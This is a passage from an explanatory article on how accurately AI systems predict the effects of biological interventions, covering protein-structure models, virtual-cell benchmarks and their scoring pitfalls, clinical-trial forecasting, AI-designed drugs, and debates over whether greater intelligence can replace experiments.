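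Grouping similar editors would also help doctors estimate the risk of rare harms. Peter Marks, a former head of the biologics centre, said in 2024 that gene-editing treatments for different liver conditions could be "99.9% identical", according to BioSpace's *Plug-and-play gene therapy*. If doctors gave ten versions to 30 patients each and saw no serious harm, 300 people would have safely received the parts that all versions share, which puts the upper limit on the risk from those parts at 1 per cent. Each version's own guide would have been tested in only 30 people, so the limit for harms it causes would be 10 per cent.

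Both documents were still drafts in November 2026, and the FDA was accepting comments on the second until the 27th. Makary and Prasad had left the agency in the spring, but their successors continued the work. Beam Therapeutics and Prime Medicine were already running patient trials of editors that might qualify. The FDA plans to keep collecting safety data after approval and could withdraw a treatment that proved less safe than it had seemed.

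## How well AI systems predict interventions now

The FDA's draft rules for gene editors depend on how well laboratory results predict what happens in patients. Researchers now use AI systems to predict those laboratory results, and a few companies use them to forecast whole clinical trials. Most of these systems learn patterns from many worked examples and apply them to new cases, rather than calculating reactions and movements as the simulation of the minimal cell JCVI-syn3A does. Biologists have many examples of protein shapes but far fewer of what a new kind of drug did to patients, so the predictions become less accurate as they move from molecules to people.

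### From a protein's shape to a drug's effect

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts how a protein folds from its amino acid sequence. DeepMind trained it on about 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had measured over half a century. The program also looks up relatives of each new protein in other species. When two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often survives only if the other changes too, so positions that change together across species are probably close together. In a 2020 contest whose organisers withheld newly measured structures, AlphaFold 2 typically placed a protein's backbone within 0.1 nanometres of the measured position, roughly the width of an atom. The next best method's error was almost three times as large.

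AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, predicts the structures of proteins together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. On a standard set of 428 known structures, it placed the small molecule within 0.2 nanometres of its measured position about three-quarters of the time. Boltz-2, which researchers at MIT and the company Recursion released in 2025, also estimates how tightly a drug binds. They report that it nearly matches the accuracy of detailed physical simulations with a thousandth of the computation.

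Matthew Masters and colleagues (2025) tested whether AlphaFold 3 and similar programs had learned physics or were reproducing examples from their training data. They changed the sequence of an enzyme that holds the fuel molecule ATP in a pocket, so that the pocket should no longer hold it. The programs still tended to put ATP there. A drug that works in a new way has no close match in the training data, so the programs may be least reliable for such drugs, where predictions would be most useful.

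Even a perfect structure is not enough to predict a drug's effect. Isoprenaline and propranolol fit into the same pocket of the same heart receptor, but isoprenaline speeds the heart up and propranolol slows it down. TGN1412, the antibody that nearly killed six volunteers in London, attached equally well to the monkey and human versions of its target, but only the human cells reacted. Predicting the effect also requires knowing how much of the drug reaches the tissue, what else it binds to, and how cells respond.

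### Changes to single letters of DNA

AlphaGenome, another DeepMind system, takes a DNA sequence of up to a million letters and predicts thousands of measurements that a laboratory could make on it, such as how active each gene is in different tissues. To predict a mutation's effect, researchers run the program on the sequence with and without the mutation and compare the results. Žiga Avsec and colleagues reported in 2025 that AlphaGenome matched or beat the best existing programs in 24 of 26 tests of predicting mutations' effects.

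One of those tests used common variants known to raise or lower the activity of a nearby gene. The researchers set a confidence cutoff at which predictions of whether activity would rise or fall were right nine times in ten. AlphaGenome's predictions met that cutoff for 41 per cent of the variants, compared with 19 per cent for the best earlier program. The predicted and measured sizes of the effects had a rank correlation of 0.49, where 1 would mean the same order. DeepMind says it has not validated the system for predictions from an individual's whole genome, and that the influence of DNA more than 100,000 letters away is still hard to capture.

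Evo 2, a model from the non-profit Arc Institute and its partners, learned to predict the next letter of DNA by training on 9.3 trillion letters from all branches of life. Its training data did not label which mutations cause disease, but evolution tends to remove harmful mutations, so a mutation that lowers the probability the model assigns to a sequence is more likely to be harmful. Arc reports that Evo 2 was over 90 per cent accurate at separating harmless from potentially harmful mutations in BRCA1, a gene that protects against breast cancer. The test data come from a 2018 experiment in which Gregory Findlay and colleagues made nearly 4,000 single-letter changes to the gene in human cells that need it to survive, and recorded which cells died. Over 70 per cent of the changes were harmless, so a program that always answered "harmless" would be over 70 per cent accurate.

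A woman could use a model with a perfect score on this test to learn whether her mutation disables the gene, but not whether she will get breast cancer. In 2017, Karoline Kuchenbaecker and colleagues estimated that about 72 per cent of women with a harmful BRCA1 mutation would develop breast cancer by the age of 80, so more than a quarter would not.

### Switching genes on and off in cells

Biologists can turn a gene's activity down or up in thousands of cells in a dish, then sequence each cell's RNA to see how the activity of every other gene has changed. A program that could predict these changes, often called a virtual cell, would save many experiments. The best-known programs include scGPT and scFoundation. Both are foundation models, meaning that their developers first trained them on data from millions of undisturbed cells and then adapted them to other tasks. GEARS, a smaller program,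 uses databases of what genes do.

Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, compared seven such programs with deliberately simple rules. Their first test used an experiment on leukaemia cells in which other researchers had switched up 100 genes one at a time and 124 pairs of genes together. The programs learned from all the single genes and half of the pairs, and then had to predict the other half. The simple rule just added up the two single effects:

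predicted level with A and B = level with A + level with B − level with neither

All seven programs had substantially larger errors than this rule.

The rule can't predict a surprise, meaning a pair of changes whose combined effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found 5,035 surprises among 124,000 combinations of a pair and a responding gene. None of the programs identified them better than a rule that always predicts no change. The programs rarely predicted that two changes would strengthen each other, and those predictions were usually wrong. This is a problem for using them to find dangerous drug combinations, because the danger often comes from this kind of interaction.

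In the second test, the programs had to predict the effect of switching down a gene that was never switched down in their training data. The simplest rule ignores which gene it is and predicts the average change across all the genes switched down in the training data. None of the deep learning programs consistently beat this rule. The only method that did was a linear model that had learned from the same kind of experiment in a different type of cell. Learning from millions of undisturbed cells helped very little, so most of the uncertainty remained despite the large amount of data.

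The comparison covered only four datasets, all from cultured cell lines and three from the same leukaemia line. Its findings are also unsettled, because other researchers disputed how to score the predictions.

### Scores that reward predicting nothing

Genes differ enormously in their normal activity, and switching one off changes most of the others very little. A program can therefore match the measured activity almost perfectly by predicting no change. Let V be the variance in normal activity between genes and v the variance of the changes. If the changes are unrelated to the normal levels, the prediction "no change" has a correlation with the result of

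1 / √(1 + v/V)

If v is 4 per cent of V, the correlation is 0.98, although the program knows nothing about the intervention.

Gao (2026), in *The Delta Gap*, shows this happening to GEARS. On 509 genes that it had not seen switched off, its predictions had a correlation of 0.977 with the measured activity, but only 0.076 with the measured changes. Gao also tried several ways to do better:

| Method | Correlation with the measured change |
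| --- | --- |
| GEARS | 0.076 |
| GEARS, retrained to match changes | 0.179 |
| The same, combined with measured effects of similar genes | 0.217 |
| The average change, whichever gene is switched off | 0.267 |
| Measured effects of the most similar genes, chosen with the answers in hand | 0.592 |

The last method is cheating, so nobody could use it for real predictions. But it shows that the training data already contained responses similar enough to more than double the best score achieved without cheating, if a program could tell which ones to use. Better programs could therefore remove much of that shortfall without new experiments.

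Gao's preprint does not support its further claim that the retrained program works in a new type of cell. Gao describes the second dataset as lung cancer cells, but Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues identify it as the leukaemia line K562, on which Gao had trained the program.

Scoring the changes can also mislead, because treated cells often differ from untreated ones in ways that have little to do with which gene was the target (Mejia, Miller and colleagues, 2025, *Diversity by Design*). Any program that predicts this shared difference gets credit for it, which is why predicting the average scores so well. Ordinary error scores have a different weakness, because thousands of unchanged genes outweigh the few that respond. Mejia and colleagues therefore measure each change from the average treated cell and give more weight to the genes that respond to that particular intervention, so that predicting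 the average gets no credit.

Miller and others extended this work to 14 datasets and 13 metrics in *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics*. On the metrics they consider well calibrated, deep learning beats the average and the linear models, and sometimes the sum of single effects. *Diversity by Design* came mostly from researchers at Shift Bioscience, a biotechnology company with an interest in such models, but its argument about the average is sound, and anyone can check it on public data.

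*Where Simple Baselines Fail*, presented at a machine learning conference in 2026, explains much of the disagreement. Across nine datasets, simple rules nearly solve about 40 per cent of the prediction tasks and make little progress on about 30 per cent. Deep learning does better on the hard tasks, but easy tasks dominate most tests and hide the gain. Even on the hard tasks, deep learning is better only at predicting which genes respond and in which direction, not the size of the response, which a doctor often needs to know to choose a dose.

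### How much of the error is noise

Noise in the measurements limits how well any program can predict them. To find out how well the measurements agree with each other, Mejia and colleagues randomly split the cells in which the same gene was targeted into two halves and use one half to predict the other. The resulting score is a little lower than the noise ceiling, the highest score that the noise allows, though researchers often treat the two as the same.

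Let S be the variance of the true changes across genes, and N the variance of the noise in the average of one half. The correlation between the two halves is

S / (S + N)

because both contain noise. A perfect program would know the true changes and have no noise of its own, so its correlation with one half would be

√(S / (S + N))

If the two halves of the data have a correlation of 0.64 with each other, a perfect program would score 0.8. A program that scores 0.5 falls short of 1 by 0.5, of which better prediction could remove 0.3. The remaining 0.2 comes from measurement noise, which averaging over more cells would reduce. Doubling the number of cells in each half would raise the highest possible score from 0.8 to about 0.88. None of the shortfall is evidence of irreducible chance, because the program is predicting an average, in which chance differences between cells cancel out. But both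 halves share any mistakes in the experiment, so a repeat in another laboratory might agree less well.

Fawkes, Hodgson and Hartford (2026), in *Knowledge Graphs and Reasoning LLMs*, used a ceiling of this kind to locate the removable error. They predicted the effect of switching off a gene by averaging the measured effects of related genes found in databases, on the idea that switching off related genes has similar effects. This simple method beat almost every trained program they compared it with. For 60 per cent of the genes, its predictions matched the measurements almost as closely as repeated measurements matched each other, so a better program would gain little there. The next 30 per cent accounted for about two thirds of the remaining gap, and the worst 10 per cent for the rest. The poorly predicted genes tended to have weak effects, which are the hardest to measure.

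Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues reported in 2024 that AlphaFold's predicted protein structures typically differ from measured ones by 0.1 nanometres, while two measurements of the same protein in different crystals differ by 0.06 nanometres. The difference between measurements is therefore more than half the size of AlphaFold's typical error. The same comparison for AlphaGenome's 0.49 would require knowing how well repeated studies agree on the size of each variant's effect.

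### Two public contests and a later model

The Arc Institute started a yearly contest, the Virtual Cell Challenge, to test these programs on data nobody had seen. For 2025, it measured about 300,000 human embryonic stem cells in which it had reduced the activity of 300 genes, one at a time. More than 1,200 teams received some of the results and submitted predictions for the rest. According to Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up*, the programs did not consistently beat simple baselines across all the scores, and almost all had a larger average error per gene than the baseline.

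They did better at telling the effects of different genes apart, but one team showed that a participant could raise this score by exaggerating every predicted change. The winners, from the company BioMap Research, found that AI alone did not reliably beat statistics on the other two scores, so they gave their program simple facts from the training data, such as how often each gene responds.

The 2026 contest was harder because teams had to predict responses in six types of cell without seeing any responses from those cells. According to Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026), they received only measurements of the undisturbed cells and a list of genes. This is closer to what medicine needs, because researchers can't experiment freely on most cells in a living patient. Illumina, which makes DNA sequencing machines, announced that it had won against about 1,500 competitors.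 It credits its own collection of intervention experiments, which covers more than 200 types of cell. This fits the earlier finding that data on interventions help most. But the announcement contains no scores and no comparison with simple rules, so the winning predictions could still be inaccurate.

The clearest sign of progress is OCCAM, a simple type of neural network that Bendidi, Kenyon-Dean and colleagues described in November (*OCCAM*, 2026). In the first stage of training, the researchers replaced some of a cell's gene readings with those of another cell, and the program learned to restore the originals. In the second, it learned to predict the effects of interventions from measured examples, using databases of gene functions and protein sequences.

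Bendidi and colleagues tested how well OCCAM predicts the effects of turning down each of 611 genes in a line of liver cells. Its training data covered those genes turned down in other cells and other genes turned down in liver cells, but not those genes turned down in liver cells. OCCAM's predictions were better than those of four competing programs, and better than copying the gene's effect from another type of cell. They also matched one half of the measurements more closely than the other half did. This is possible because the predictions, unlike the other half of the measurements, have no measurement noise of their own.

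OCCAM also predicted the combined effects of 111 pairs of genes more accurately than adding their single effects did, using data from the experiment on which seven programs had failed a year earlier. Part of the gain may come from reducing noise, since adding two measured effects also adds their errors, which a trained network can smooth out. In cell types new to the program, OCCAM was the best at telling different interventions apart, but predicting levels of gene activity remained difficult.

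All of these programs predict the average RNA levels in one type of cell in a dish. If someone turned down the insulin receptor gene in liver cells, OCCAM might predict quite well which other genes would respond, but it could not predict the blood sugar of the woman with diabetes, which also depends on her muscles, her pancreas and what she eats.

### Forecasting clinical trials

Some companies try to skip these steps and forecast what a drug will do in patients. The Copenhagen start-up BioinvestGPT uses DNA data to simulate patients who match a trial's entry criteria. In July 2026 it gave Reuters its forecasts for several prominent trials before the results were known. Reuters reported in October that six of the trials now had results, and that five of those six forecasts were right.

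BioinvestGPT correctly predicted that Novartis's muscular dystrophy drug del-desiran would show an insignificant benefit. The trial's failure surprised others. Novartis had expected the drug to earn up to $5 billion a year, and its shares fell 11 per cent. BioinvestGPT also correctly predicted success for a melanoma vaccine and a pneumococcal vaccine, a weak benefit for the heart drug Wainua, and failure for the heart drug ziltivekimab. Its one mistake was to predict success for pelacarsen, another heart drug.

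Six trials are too few to measure accuracy. If the method is right with probability p each time, independently, the chance that it gets at least five of six right is

6p⁵(1 − p) + p⁶

With five of six predictions correct, the usual 95 per cent range for the method's true accuracy runs from 36 to 99.6 per cent. A method that is right 36 per cent of the time has about a 2.5 per cent chance of getting five or more right out of six, and one that is right 99.6 per cent of the time has about a 2.4 per cent chance of making at least one mistake. Tossing a coin would give five or more correct predictions 11 per cent of the time. Predicting failure for every trial would have got four of the six right, if the weak benefit counts as a failure.

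BioinvestGPT sells its method, and Reuters does not say who chose the trials. Sharing the forecasts in advance was still much better than explaining the results afterwards. The company has also predicted failure for two trials of the drug litifilimab in lupus and for trials of zasocitinib in two bowel diseases, with results due by the end of 2026. If all four forecasts are right, its record will be nine of ten and the range will narrow to 55 to 99.7 per cent.

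Diana Gallagher of Biogen, which is developing litifilimab, objects that regulators have approved only two biologic drugs for lupus, so a program trained on past trials could be prone to predicting failure. Such a program might often be right without using any information about the drug. Evidence that BioinvestGPT predicts outcomes more accurately than each disease's failure rate alone could answer her objection, but gathering it would take many more than ten trials.

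Larger and more independent tests exist, though they measure somewhat different things. In 2019, Andrew Lo, Kien Wei Siah and Chi Heem Wong, then at MIT, reported results from a program they had trained on thousands of past drug projects. Given one drug that regulators later approved and one that they did not, it ranked the approved drug higher 78 per cent of the time for drugs in mid-stage trials and 81 per cent for drugs in late-stage trials, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The most useful information included the trial results so far, how quickly the trials had recruited patients, and the company's track record, so the program could rank projects without modelling how the drugs worked.

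General-purpose language models can also forecast the results of some experiments. In 2024 Xiaoliang Luo and colleagues gave models and neuroscientists two versions of a recent abstract, one with the real result and one with an altered result. The models picked the real one 81 per cent of the time and the neuroscientists 63 per cent. This is good evidence that the models had learned patterns in how such experiments turn out, and that experts miss some of them. But a drug developer has to predict a result without being shown two options, one of which is correct.

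Trial forecasts have a noise ceiling too. Researchers often make a late-stage trial large enough to detect a drug that works as hoped 90 per cent of the time, and accept a 2.5 per cent chance that a useless drug will appear to work. If half of the drugs work, someone who knew exactly which ones would predict

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.975 ≈ 94 per cent

of the results correctly. The other 6 per cent would depend on which patients happened to join and which treatment each received. Larger trials would raise the ceiling, and even a perfect forecast of the trial would leave the effect on each patient unknown.

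### Drugs that AI helped to design

Developing a drug is a harder test of AI than making a forecast, because the drug has to work. By late 2026 the FDA had not approved any drug from a company built around AI, according to Mint, and only a few of these companies had reached late-stage trials. Isomorphic Labs, which grew out of DeepMind's work on AlphaFold, had not yet tested a drug in a person.

Insilico Medicine is one of the companies with a drug in late-stage trials. Its best-known drug, rentosertib, is for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Insilico used AI both to pick the target, a protein called TNIK, and to design the molecule. In 2025 Zuojun Xu and colleagues published a trial of 71 patients that compared three dosing plans with a placebo. After 12 weeks, patients on the highest daily dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air than at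 the start, while those on the placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. But each of these groups had fewer than 20 patients, and judging from their published ranges, the true difference could be anywhere from about zero to roughly 240 millilitres. The result is encouraging for an AI-chosen target, but it is far from proof that the drug works.

Zasocitinib, the drug that BioinvestGPT expects to fail in bowel disease, has gone further in development. Takeda announced in December 2025 that the drug had succeeded in two late-stage trials in psoriasis, a skin disease, and the FDA was reviewing it in late 2026. Software from the company Schrödinger, which combines physical simulation with machine learning, helped design the molecule. Whether this makes it an AI-designed drug depends on the definition. AI did not find its target, an enzyme called TYK2. Takeda's research chief, Andy Plump,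 told Reuters that the target came from human genetics and that machine learning helped to "polish" the pill. The FDA had approved another TYK2 blocker for psoriasis in 2022, so doctors already knew that blocking the enzyme worked.

BenevolentAI, a British company, has had both success and failure in clinical trials. In early 2020 its researchers used AI to search for existing drugs that might treat Covid-19 and proposed baricitinib, an arthritis pill. Large trials later showed that it reduced deaths, and the FDA approved it for Covid-19 in 2022. The company's own eczema drug, BEN-2293, was safe in a 2023 trial but did not relieve itching or inflammation better than a placebo.

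In 2024, Madura Jayatunga and colleagues found that of 24 AI-discovered molecules that had completed the first stage of human trials, 21 had succeeded, well above the usual rate. That stage mainly tests safety and how the body handles the drug, both of which depend heavily on the molecule. In the second stage, which tests whether the drug works, only 4 of 10 had succeeded, which is about the usual rate. With only ten drugs, the true rate could be anywhere from 12 to 74 per cent. The results still suggest that AI has improved the molecules more than the choice of biological targets.

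### Why approval rates differ

It is hard to judge whether AI improves a drug's chance of approval because published figures for the existing rate disagree. Vas Narasimhan, the head of Novartis, hopes that AI will raise the rate for drugs entering human trials from 8 to 12 per cent within a decade, according to Hindustan Times' *Biology Is Outsmarting Investors Betting Billions on AI Drugs*. Reuters already gives a rate of around 12 per cent for drug candidates.

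Both numbers match well-known studies. The trade group BIO and its partners reported 7.9 per cent in 2021, and Joseph DiMasi and colleagues at Tufts University and elsewhere reported 11.8 per cent in 2016. Each study multiplied the success rates of successive stages:

| Stage | BIO, 2011–2020 | DiMasi and colleagues, drugs first tested 1995–2007 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Phase 1 (mainly safety) to phase 2 | 52.0% | 59.5% |
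| Phase 2 (first signs of benefit) to phase 3 | 28.9% | 35.5% |
| Phase 3 (large trials) to application | 57.8% | 62.0% |
| Application to approval | 90.6% | 90.4% |
| All stages | 7.9% | 11.8% |

The main difference is what they counted. BIO counted each combination of a drug and a disease separately, while DiMasi and colleagues counted each drug once and called it a success if regulators approved it for any use. If a company tries a drug against three diseases and it works against one, BIO would record one success in three attempts, and DiMasi and colleagues would record one success in one. They also covered different periods and companies and treated missing records differently. Wong, Siah and Lo also counted combinations of drug and disease, but they traced each project through its trials and estimated a success rate of 13.8 per cent.

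So 8 per cent is a reasonable figure for a drug tried against one disease, and 12 per cent for a drug that may be tried against several. The improvement Narasimhan hopes for would count only if success were measured the same way before and after. Either figure also gives forecasters a baseline, because someone who predicted that every drug entering human trials would fail would be right about nine times in ten.

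### The wrong key or the wrong lock

Phase 2, usually the first real test of a drug's target, has the lowest success rate of any stage in both studies. Daphne Koller, who founded the AI drug company Insitro, compares a drug to a key and its target to a lock. AI has improved the keys, but according to the Hindustan Times article, the typical failed drug fits its lock, and opening that lock doesn't help the patient.

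In an early trial, the drug pelacarsen lowered lipoprotein(a), a particle that carries cholesterol in the blood, by up to 80 per cent. People with high levels of this particle have more heart attacks. Yet in September 2026 Novartis said that the drug had not reduced heart attacks and strokes in its large trial. The molecule worked as designed, so better predictions of its shape or binding would not have revealed the problem. BioinvestGPT simulated the patients as well as the drug, but it still predicted the trial's result incorrectly. Its co-founder said afterwards that the company had got the mechanism wrong because it had ignored inherited differences in the particle's size. That explanation may be right, but the company found it after seeing the result, so it needs to be tested on another trial.

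Other failures do come from the molecule. Alex Devereson of the consultancy McKinsey told the Wall Street Journal that about a quarter of failures in mid-stage and late-stage trials come from safety problems that arise when a drug affects something other than its target. Better predictions of binding could in principle prevent many of these failures by letting researchers check a molecule against thousands of human proteins before anyone takes it, but Devereson says that current AI models struggle to predict such effects. Vertex gave about 50 AI firms access to its data on 10,000 compounds, and its executive chairman, Jeff Leiden, says that none of them produced a working drug.

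The best evidence about targets still comes from people. Eric Minikel and colleagues found in 2024 that a drug was 2.6 times more likely to get from its first human trial to the market if genetic studies linked its target to the disease. Being born with a less active version of a gene is like taking a weak drug against it from before birth, so studying thousands of such people can show what a lifelong treatment might do. This kind of evidence supported TYK2 as a target before anyone designed zasocitinib. For many diseases nobody has found such a gene, so researchers have to choose a target from experiments on cells and animals, the same kind of experiments that made TGN1412 look safe.

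## How far greater intelligence could narrow the gap

So far the woman's doctor has had a machine that only calculates. A more capable machine might also propose theories, design instruments and choose experiments, and so supply some of the data on drug targets that today's AI systems lack. Heads of AI companies, their critics and drug company executives disagree about how much this would achieve. They often argue about three things at once: how fast biological knowledge will grow, how many experiments that will take, and whether the outcome of any intervention will become certain. Someone could expect fast progress from few experiments and still think no outcome will ever be certain.

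### Amodei's compressed century

Dario Amodei worked in biology and neuroscience before he co-founded Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times faster than a person.

Amodei lists five things that would still limit a far more intelligent AI. Cells and animals grow at their own speed, so experiments take time. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where researchers have too few results to choose between their many theories. Some systems are so complex or chaotic that even this AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than people can now. Laws and ethics restrict what anyone may do to human beings. The fifth limit is physical law, which determines, for example, how little energy computing can use. Amodei expects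 AI to find ways around many of these limits over time, but not around the laws of physics.

Amodei envisions AI as a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments, runs them through laboratory robots or human assistants, and invents new ways of measuring. This is his reply to biologists, who often object that AI can analyse data but can't produce better data. He estimates that biology makes about one major discovery a year, usually a tool for measuring or altering living things, and that these discoveries drive more than half of its progress. He thinks they could come ten times as often with enough talent.

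His best evidence is that many of them could have come sooner. Biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, the bacterial defence system behind modern gene editing, but took another 25 years to turn it into an editing tool. However, some of that time went on experiments that smarter biologists might have done earlier but could hardly have skipped. In 2007 researchers at the food company Danisco showed that CRISPR protects bacteria from viruses, and in 2011 Emmanuelle Charpentier's group discovered an extra piece of RNA that the system needs.

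At ten times the rate, 50 to 100 years of progress would take five to ten years. Amodei is very sceptical that AI could fit 100 years of progress into one year, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

In the essay, the five to ten years start when such an AI arrives, but in his more recent statements they seem to start from the present. In September 2026 he wrote on X that most human disease could be cured in about five to ten years, as Mint reports. *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade* (Mion, 2026) linked the prediction to Claude's discovery of a molecular machine that might offer a new way to edit genes.

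In a November video for investors, released before Anthropic's public share sale, Amodei said that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in less than a decade (Constantin, 2026, *Can AI cure cancer?*). Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister, called this impossible for cancer, Alzheimer's and mental illness. Amodei had said in July that AI was not yet producing ten years of scientific progress every year (IBTimes UK, *AI Could Help Cure Cancer and Alzheimer's Faster*).

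If he is right about the speed, a tenfold acceleration would give people in 2036 roughly the biology they would otherwise have had in 2126. Biologists with that knowledge might still be unable to predict with certainty what a drug will do to a patient. The last hundred years of progress brought insulin, antibiotics and gene editing, but made no outcome certain.

### How thinking can replace tests

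Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* warns against building superhuman AI. Part of its online supplement, *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, accepts that even very fast thinkers would sometimes have to wait for results. It compares them to a shopper who spends two hours travelling on horseback and one hour in the shop. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the trip from 180 minutes to 72, but no vehicle can cut it below 60.

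If a share p of a job becomes k times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

With p = 2/3 and k = 10, this gives 2.5. OpenAI says in a policy paper that clinical trials take nearly 7.5 years on average. If the rest of a drug's development takes another 4.5 years and AI does that part instantly, the whole process becomes only 1.6 times faster.

Yudkowsky and Soares think this comparison is too pessimistic, because better thinking can also reduce the number of tests and the time each one takes. A clever reasoner may notice that old data already contain the answer, find a quicker test that is just as reliable, or run several experiments at once and separate the results by calculation. They point to the Human Genome Project, which mapped most of the genome in its last two years and finished two years early because researchers kept improving their methods.

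Greater intelligence could sharply reduce the number of experiments needed. Suppose a disease has a thousand equally likely explanations, and exactly one is right. A researcher who tests them one at a time needs about 500 experiments on average. If she can design yes-or-no experiments that each rule out half of the remaining explanations, she needs only ten, because 2^10 is 1,024. She could run all ten at once if each divides the list in a different way. Nine would not be enough, because nine yes-or-no results have only 512 combinations. So in this example, intelligence can reduce the number of experiments from about 500 to ten, but no further unless existing data already contain some of the results.

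They also suggest running many quick, unreliable tests in parallel and combining the results. This works only if the tests fail for different reasons. Repeating the monkey tests of TGN1412 a thousand times would have given the same reassuring result, because the monkeys all lacked the kind of cell that made the six men ill.

Yudkowsky and Soares's main example of thought replacing a test is Einstein's theory of general relativity, which could fully account for the orbit of Mercury when Newton's theory could not. They say that careful thinkers could therefore tell that Einstein was right before the eclipse of May 1919, when astronomers measured how much the Sun bends starlight. By their account, this test came eight years after the theory, and the delay did not hold back science.

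In 1911, eight years before the 1919 eclipse, Einstein had not finished the theory, and he predicted that the Sun would bend starlight by only half the amount he later calculated. A German expedition travelled to Crimea to measure the bending during the eclipse of August 1914, but war stopped it. Einstein found his mistake in November 1915, while completing the theory, without any measurement of starlight. The episode supports the claim that thinking can replace a test, but it also shows that a brilliant thinker can publish a prediction that is wrong by a factor of two. A successful expedition in 1914 would have exposed the error more than a year earlier.

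### The case against "thinkism"

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired* magazine, coined the word "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published on The Technium, he argues that nobody could work out how the human body functions just by reading all existing research and thinking about it. Cells take time to grow, and physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about particles without a collider. Simulations can pick out promising ideas, but he says they run faster than the real thing only because they leave something out, and researchers still have to check them against real bodies, which change at their own pace.

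Kelly and Amodei both use particle physics to show that data can run out, and both expect AI to speed up discovery a great deal. But Kelly goes too far when he implies that reading alone reveals nothing new. In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist with no medical training, noticed that some papers described thick blood in people with Raynaud's syndrome, which makes the fingers turn white and numb in the cold, while others reported that fish oil makes blood flow more easily. Apparently nobody had connected the two, so he suggested treating Raynaud's with fish oil. Reading gave him the idea, but it took a small trial in 1989 to show that fish oil helped patients whose Raynaud's had no underlying disease and not those in whom another disease caused it.

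Transformer, an online publication about AI, argued in August 2026 that most of the necessary data on cancer doesn't exist. AlphaFold could learn from the Protein Data Bank, a collection of measured protein structures, but there is no "Cancer Data Bank", and cancer is more than 200 diseases. Much of the old data is also in poor condition, because researchers recorded results in paper notebooks or in files from obsolete programs and often left out details that later turned out to matter.

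Robots could collect more data, but Jacob Kimmel, who runs the longevity company NewLimit, told Transformer that they still struggle with laboratory work. Handling a wriggling mouse pup, for example, takes constant small adjustments. Kimmel also points out that even perfect robots could not make some measurements much faster. To find out whether a drug lengthens monkeys' lives, researchers have to wait for the monkeys to grow old.

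### What Bayes' rule settles

Whether thinking is enough depends on how much the existing data can reveal, and Bayes' rule gives an exact way to state this. For two theories, A and B,

odds of A against B after the data = odds before × P(data | A) / P(data | B)

P(data | A) is the probability of seeing those data if A is true. If both theories make the data equally probable, the fraction is one and the odds don't change, however powerful the computer. But if the theories give the data different probabilities that nobody has worked out, computation alone can change the odds.

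The biologist who counted 100 insulin receptors on a liver cell was in the first position. Her count fitted both slow and fast loss of receptors, so the fraction was one. After an hour on a drug that halves production, slow loss would leave about 95 receptors and fast loss about 50. If she then counted 93, with a standard error of 10, that result would be about 10,000 times more probable under slow loss than under fast loss. This single measurement would turn even odds into about 10,000 to 1 in favor of slow loss. She could have used a computer to work out beforehand that this would be a good time to count again.

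Protein structure is close to the other end of the scale. The sequences of related proteins contained patterns that would be improbable if a protein folded differently, but nobody could extract enough information from them by hand. AlphaFold could, without any new measurement of the protein in question, though it did need the measured structures of many other proteins. Reis-Filho and Chang, writing about AI in medicine in August 2026, add that researchers could check its predictions quickly.

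Mercury's orbit is an intermediate case, because astronomers already had the data but lacked one of the theories. By 1915 they put the unexplained part of Mercury's motion at 45 arcseconds a century, give or take 5. Einstein's equations gave 43. The rival explanation was unseen matter near the Sun, which could have produced almost any value. If every value between 0 and 200 arcseconds is equally likely under that explanation, the measurement is about 15 times more probable under Einstein's theory. More computing with Newton's equations would not have revealed this, because someone first had to think of the alternative theory. The calculation could then be done with pen and paper.

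The result also depends on the odds beforehand. Astronomers had explained the irregular motion of Uranus by an unseen planet, and in 1846 they found Neptune almost exactly where they had predicted. Because of that success, an astronomer might have started out thinking unseen matter ten times more likely than Einstein's theory. That astronomer would have ended up favouring Einstein by only 1.5 to 1. So the eclipse was still worth observing, although Yudkowsky and Soares think the theory was clearly correct before it.

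Greater intelligence would usually help least with untested drug targets. Suppose a protein is abundant in the lungs of people with a scarring disease. The protein may cause the scarring, or the scarring may cause cells to make more of the protein. Both explanations fit what doctors see, and a million more samples of scarred lung would not distinguish them. Testing a drug that blocks the protein would, because the drug should slow the scarring only if the protein is a cause.

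However, the fraction is rarely exactly one, and this is the optimists' best argument. Twenty independent hints, each only 1.1 times as probable if the target is right as if it is wrong, multiply the odds that it is right by 1.1^20, or almost seven. People struggle to find and combine hints scattered across thousands of papers, and a superhuman reader might do it easily. But if all twenty hints come from the same strain of mouse, they may share an error and provide little more evidence than one.

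Reis-Filho and Chang describe a direct test of how much can be learned from existing evidence. They had teams of AI agents revisit 20 important past decisions by drug companies, using only the evidence available at the time. The agents sometimes decided better than the companies had. In other cases they repeated the failure because the evidence for the right choice did not exist yet. Hindsight may partly explain some of the successes, since a language model may have read during training how a drug turned out. The repeated failures are harder to dismiss, and a more intelligent agent with the same evidence would probably have made some of them too.

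Some readers of Amodei's essay thought it underestimates AI. One objected on LessWrong that he considers only machines slightly smarter than people, when later ones could be far smarter and have vastly more energy and computing power. Another asked how anyone could be confident that none of his bottlenecks can be avoided. Nobody can be, and faster robots or better laboratory tissues may remove several of them. But until someone did an experiment, even a computer the size of a planet would be left with the same probability of a given outcome, and that probability would be less than one.

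### Faster proof of benefit, slower proof of safety

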